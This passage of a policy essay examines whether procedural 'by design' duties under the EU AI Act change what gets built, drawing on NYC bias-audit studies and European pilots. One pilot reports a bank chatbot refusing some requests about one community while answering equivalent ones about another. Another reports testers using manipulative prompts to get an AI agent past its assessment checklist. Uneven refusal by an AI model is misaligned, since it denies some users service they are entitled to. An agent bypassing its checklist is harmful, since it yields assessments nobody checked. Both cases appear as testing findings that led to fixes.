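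He connects the method to AI regulation in "From the AI Act to responsible innovation: The potential of legal design research", a 2026 chapter in a volume on the ethics of AI in biomedical engineering. TUM lists the chapter as peer-reviewed. Its title suggests that a company can comply with the Act without yet innovating responsibly. *Between Permission and Protection* (2025) links the Act and responsible innovation more closely. It contrasts the protective approach used for medicines, where a company must show that a product is beneficial before selling it, with the permissive approach that has prevailed in the digital sector. It considers neither suitable for AI and suggests that the EU seems to be following a third in the AI Act, based on responsible innovation.

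Djeffal and colleagues had already argued in their health article that technical standards and similar mechanisms would not be enough to make the Act work well. They said more research was needed and named legal design as one of several models for it, but warned that legal design would have to adapt to the many new laws.

The AI Act's rule on human oversight shows what such research could contribute. A compliance officer can confirm that the benefit software has an override button and that caseworkers have been trained. A legal design researcher could build two versions of the screen, one that shows the software's recommendation straight away and one that asks for the caseworker's own view first. The researcher would then include some wrong recommendations in a set of test cases and count how many the caseworkers catch with each version. If they catch far more with the second, the city would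 have evidence that asking for the caseworker's view first makes oversight more effective, which it could not have learned from the text of the Act.

Djeffal may be able to run tests like this. Until February 2028, he is co-leading a project on how the administration of a mid-sized German city can apply the law more efficiently.

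## Do duties to reflect change what gets built?

Some of the best evidence on this question comes from factories. In the 1990s, 14 American states began requiring manufacturers to review their production processes and set their own goals and procedures for reducing toxic chemicals. The states did not prescribe the technology. Scholars call this management-based regulation, and it closely resembles the procedural duties in Djeffal's work. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, used data on just over 31,000 plants to compare those that had to plan with those that did not. The plants that had to plan cut their total toxic releases by more. They were also more likely to reduce chemicals at source, for instance by switching solvents, so at least some of them changed how they made things.

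The companies reported these releases themselves. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, a study of similar programmes, warns that closer monitoring can raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify the figures. Part of the fall could therefore come from a change in reporting.

The result carries over to AI only in part. A plant that uses less solvent saves money, whereas a provider that makes its benefits software fairer to seasonal workers may gain nothing. Harm from AI is also harder to detect. *Management-Based Regulation* (2003) examines rules of this type in food safety, chemical accidents and pollution prevention, where investigators can often trace the damage afterwards, but someone whom software wrongly rejects for a job may never find out about the error. Bennear's study still shows that a duty to plan can produce more than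 paperwork.

### Compliance on paper

Many organisations do respond to legal duties with paperwork alone. The American sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how employers responded to civil rights law, which banned discrimination without specifying how to comply. Employers created equal opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures. In her 2016 book *Working Law*, Edelman argued that judges came to accept these structures as evidence of fair treatment without asking whether they worked. Adopting the forms the law requires without changing the conduct it targets is usually called symbolic compliance. In his 2020 article *Privacy Law's False Promise*, the legal scholar Ari Waldman made a similar argument that privacy officers, training sessions and impact assessments can take the place of actually protecting people's data.

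Neither was writing about Djeffal, but the objection also applies to his approach, because he relies on assessments and documentation too. His best reply is that a law by design obligation also sets a legal goal, so perfect documentation doesn't excuse a product that fails to meet it. This reply holds only if a regulator examines the product itself.

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify applicants. Auditors compare groups by calculating an "impact ratio". If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.45 divided by 0.5, or 0.9. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio and doesn't require employers to fix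 a tool that scores badly.

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students search for audit reports and notices as a job applicant would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Across 391 employers, the students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had published both. The sample overrepresented companies that hire Cornell graduates.

These figures don't show how many employers broke the law. A tool is covered only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a human's. So two companies can use the same software but have different duties, and an outsider can't tell which one the law covers. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

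The published results also looked suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 impact ratios fell below 0.8, although auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market do worse. Some auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. The duty to publish gave employers a reason to hide bad results, because a bad ratio is evidence for anyone who wants to sue, while not publishing risks a city fine of at most $1,500 per violation per day.

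Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, later collected the 116 audits they could find that were published up to November 2024. More than half, 53 per cent, contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This is less of a contradiction than it seems, because one audit can contain many ratios. But 83 per cent lacked the race or sex of some applicants, which can change the result substantially. Suppose that in the example above the tool also assessed 30 people of unknown sex. If all 30 were women and the tool rejected them all, it advanced 45 of 130 women, and the ratio drops from 0.9 to 0.69. Some audits used invented applicants with scores from a random number generator. These are a clear case of symbolic compliance, because an employer can learn nothing about its tool from them.

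In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law and called the enforcement "ineffective". According to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the responsible department had reviewed 32 published bias audits and found one problem. The comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. They also made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75 per cent never reached the department. *Addressing Housing Discrimination Complaints* (2025), a newsletter from the Office of the New York State Comptroller that also covers the AI audit, adds that the department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI. The department has agreed to most of the recommended changes.

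Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that the law led some employers to stop using AI hiring tools altogether, even without enforcement. Nobody knows whether applicants were better off, because no law requires employers to audit their human recruiters.

Local Law 144 is a poor test of Djeffal's whole position. It binds employers, who mostly rent their software, but not the vendors. It also requires employers to measure and disclose, but not to weigh the results or act on them. Still, a procedural duty seems to fail when the parties it binds have much discretion over whether it applies to them. The AI Act has a similar weakness, since a provider can conclude that its own system is not high-risk, but a market surveillance authority can overrule that conclusion.

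### Early evidence from Europe

Direct evidence on the AI Act's high-risk duties will take years to emerge. The EU has postponed these duties, as the Commission proposed in November 2025. According to Buscemi and colleagues, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems such as the housing benefit software, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other safety laws already cover.

Assessments have also been studied less than the enthusiasm for them would suggest. *Regulation by Design* (Prifti, Morley and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 174 articles on using design to regulate. Most dealt with requirements to build into a system, and only 22 concentrated on ways of assessing one. Recent work on the AI Act's fundamental rights impact assessment is still mostly about what the assessment should cover. For instance, an August 2026 article listed on the research page *AI Governance and Regulation*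 argues that the assessment reaches further than the GDPR's data protection impact assessment, because it considers interference with rights as well as measurable damage and applies even where there is no personal data.

Buscemi and colleagues describe two pilots. The first tested a customer chatbot for a Luxembourg bank. The researchers started with seven categories of customers who might face bias and had eleven after a workshop with the bank's customer service staff. The staff sketched more than 100 test questions in English, French and German, which the researchers turned into thousands of test runs. The chatbot showed no overt discrimination, but it refused some requests about one community as inappropriate while answering equivalent requests about another, and the bank decided to adjust it.

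People who knew the customers widened the inquiry, which turned up a fault nobody was looking for, and the bank resolved to change the product. A duty to reflect is supposed to achieve this, but the bank was collaborating voluntarily. Buscemi and colleagues acknowledge that their cases can't show whether the method improved the outcome, which would require a controlled comparison.

The second pilot involved an Italian start-up that sells an AI agent for writing data protection impact assessments. The agent asks the user questions from a checklist and then generates a risk report. Testers tried to get around the checklist with manipulative prompts. The agent was vulnerable at first, so the company added safeguards. A small firm might use such a product to catch questions it would otherwise have missed. The firm could also use the product to produce an assessment that nobody there has thought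 about, and the regulator might not be able to tell which of the two had happened.

### Designers as rule-makers

Design duties raise another problem even when firms comply sincerely. Almada (2023), in *Regulation by Design and the Governance of Technological Futures*, argues that these duties turn software designers into rule-makers. If a statute requires a system to be appropriately accurate, the designers decide what this means in practice. They may choose between the most accurate model they can build and a less accurate one that people can understand. The software then applies their decision to everyone. The designers are unelected and don't have to follow the procedures that bind a legislature.

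This problem gets worse over time. Courts can reinterpret a statute without changing its wording, but someone has to rewrite the software to match. Suppose the developers of the housing benefit system estimate a seasonal worker's income from the last three months, and a court later rules that the city must look at the whole year. If few people still understand that part of the code, the city may keep applying the old interpretation for a long time. Replacing the system may not help either, since designers often have to make the new system behave like the old one. Some organisations still depend on mainframe software from the 1970s.

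Almada's objection concerns software that enforces legal requirements automatically, which is narrower than Djeffal's law by design obligation. It still applies to Djeffal, because discretion over the means is hard to separate from discretion over what the goal requires. Deciding how to measure a person's income, for example, involves some of both. Djeffal could reply that somebody has to interpret any general rule, and that the legislature often doesn't know enough to write a more specific one.

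Almada would keep design duties and use them to force better engineering. Lawmakers could require modular software, so that developers can replace the income calculation without touching the rest, and automatic logs that let them trace a bad result to its source. They could also require established design patterns that other engineers will recognise. Beyond the software, regulators could order recalls and preserve knowledge about old systems before the people who built them retire.

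This is close to Djeffal's principle of designability, but it gives an inspector something to check. It also fits Djeffal's claim that the duties last as long as the technology, since lasting duties have little effect if nobody can change the system. The remedy makes a bad interpretation easier to correct later, but the designers still make the first choice. Almada also notes that most AI developers depend on tools from a few providers and can't alter them. A supplier that builds the city's system on another company's language model may be unable to change the model, however modular its own code is.

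### When design goals conflict

European legislation contains 45 design goals, so designers also have to decide which to prioritize when they conflict. In *“By design” principles considered harmful*, the computer scientist Jukka Ruohonen points out that EU law promotes both data that is "open by design" and products that are "secure by default". Finland followed the first principle and published geolocation data, which later looked like a mistake because the data allegedly contained sensitive details about critical infrastructure. Similarly, the EU's Data Act promotes people's access to the data their products generate, but its Cyber Resilience Act limits the data a connected product may process to what is necessary, which leaves less for owners to access.

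Ruohonen criticises legislators who use these principles as slogans. Some of the contradictions appear only at the extremes, since hardly anyone who favours open data wants a network without access controls. Ruohonen also proposes a modest remedy, asking legislators to check whether a principle is proportionate to the others before adding it to a law, and to write in exemptions where necessary. Djeffal already says lawmakers have to settle conflicts between goals, so up to this point Ruohonen is asking for better drafting.

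Some conflicts, however, will remain however the law is drafted. Moraes cites a theoretical analysis suggesting that a model can't be usefully accurate while satisfying both fairness and differential privacy, a technique that adds random noise to protect individuals' data. The law has methods for such cases, including the proportionality test that courts use when one right limits another. But courts usually apply the test after a dispute, and the designer has to choose beforehand. If the statute doesn't specify who should bear the loss, a company can thoroughly document its reasoning and still favour the goal that costs it least.

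### What the affected person can enforce

A claimant who loses her housing benefit because of such a choice needs a way to challenge it. The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt has proposed "legal protection by design" for this reason. In Moraes's account, this means building technology so that people can still dispute how a rule applies to them, and a court or authority can still end the dispute with a binding decision. Hildebrandt contrasts this with "legal by design", where software applies the rule automatically and allows neither.

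For the housing benefit system, legal protection by design could mean that the refusal letter lists the facts the software used, the claimant can correct them with an official who has the power to reverse the decision, and the city keeps records a court can examine. An impact assessment might also lead the city to adopt these measures, but under legal protection by design they would not depend on the assessment's conclusions.

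Djeffal's reading of Article 22 of the GDPR shows that he agrees with much of this. The gap is larger where a caseworker formally decides and the software only advises. Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2025) write in *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* that the Act gives affected people little formal role beyond the rights to complain to an authority and to request an explanation of a decision, and protection for whistle-blowers.

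Fundamental rights only partly fill this gap. Lewis and colleagues report that the EU's Court of Justice has let people rely directly on the Charter's right to non-discrimination, but not on its right to information and consultation for workers. A job applicant might therefore be able to sue over a discriminatory tool, while employees who weren't consulted about its introduction would have to rely on another law.

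Protection by design can become symbolic too. Moraes's own example is the cookie banner, which is supposed to let people control how websites track them, but many banners use deceptive layouts that lead people to accept more tracking than they realise. In New York, the students looking for notices to applicants clicked through 17 pages on average and often still failed to find one. A right to contest has the advantage that the person with the most to gain can use it. A claimant who is refused a benefit can go to court, whereas it is mainly up to a regulator to enforce the provider's duty to manage risks.

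### What regulators would need to learn from assessments

To do that job, regulators have to see what firms find. New York had no central collection of audits, and Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching for them. Some employers overwrote last year's report with the new one, so the old results disappeared. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit every audit to the enforcing agency, that the agency publish them all in one place, and that each audit use a standard machine-readable format and include the tool's version number. Without the version number, a researcher can't tell whether a better ratio reflects better software or different applicants.

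European authorities will have stronger powers than New York's department, which depends on complaints. Under the AI Act they can demand a provider's technical documentation and even its source code. But they will have trouble coordinating. In Ireland alone, Lewis and colleagues count 10 agencies and departments that supervise the product laws linked to the Act, and nine bodies that protect fundamental rights. If each keeps its findings in its own format, they may not notice that the same model is failing in both a hospital and a benefits office. Lewis and colleagues suggest adapting the EU's open data practices so that authorities can exchange and compare what they learn.

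The AI Act doesn't require the machine-readable reporting this would take, as Thibault Schrepel, who studies law and complexity, found when he compared eight EU digital laws in *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* (2025). He also objects that only the Commission can start a revision, and that even after a technological breakthrough it "may" propose one but doesn't have to. A national authority that found the same fault in dozens of assessments would still have no power to start a revision.

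Smaller faults may never reach an authority. The Luxembourg bank's discovery stayed with the bank, because the Act reserves formal reporting mainly for serious incidents. Other companies' chatbots probably refuse requests in the same uneven way, and each company will have to find this out for itself. Regulators would need to give companies a way to report such findings and a reason to do so. New York's experience suggests that a company won't volunteer evidence that others can use against it in court. Confidential reporting to the authority would make disclosure easier, but it would also keep the findings from the people affected, so it can't replace their right to an explanation.

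The Italian start-up took part in a pilot for a regulatory sandbox, an arrangement in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision. It had to pay to run the AI models itself, which limited the number of tests. If this is typical, regulators will learn mostly about problems that rich companies can afford to look for. Buscemi and colleagues also cite a review of ten years of sandboxes in finance, which found limited evidence that benefits to participating firms led to wider improvements in regulation. They recommend setting objectives in advance and keeping negative results.

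Even a complete archive of assessments wouldn't show whether the duty to write them had changed anything. Bennear could study this because only some states had adopted planning rules, and plants in all states reported to the same inventory. The AI Act's duties will apply to the whole EU at once, so regulators who want a comparison would have to start collecting data before December 2027. They could record how often claimants overturn a refusal of housing benefit, broken down by group, in cities that already assess their software and in cities that are waiting until they have to.
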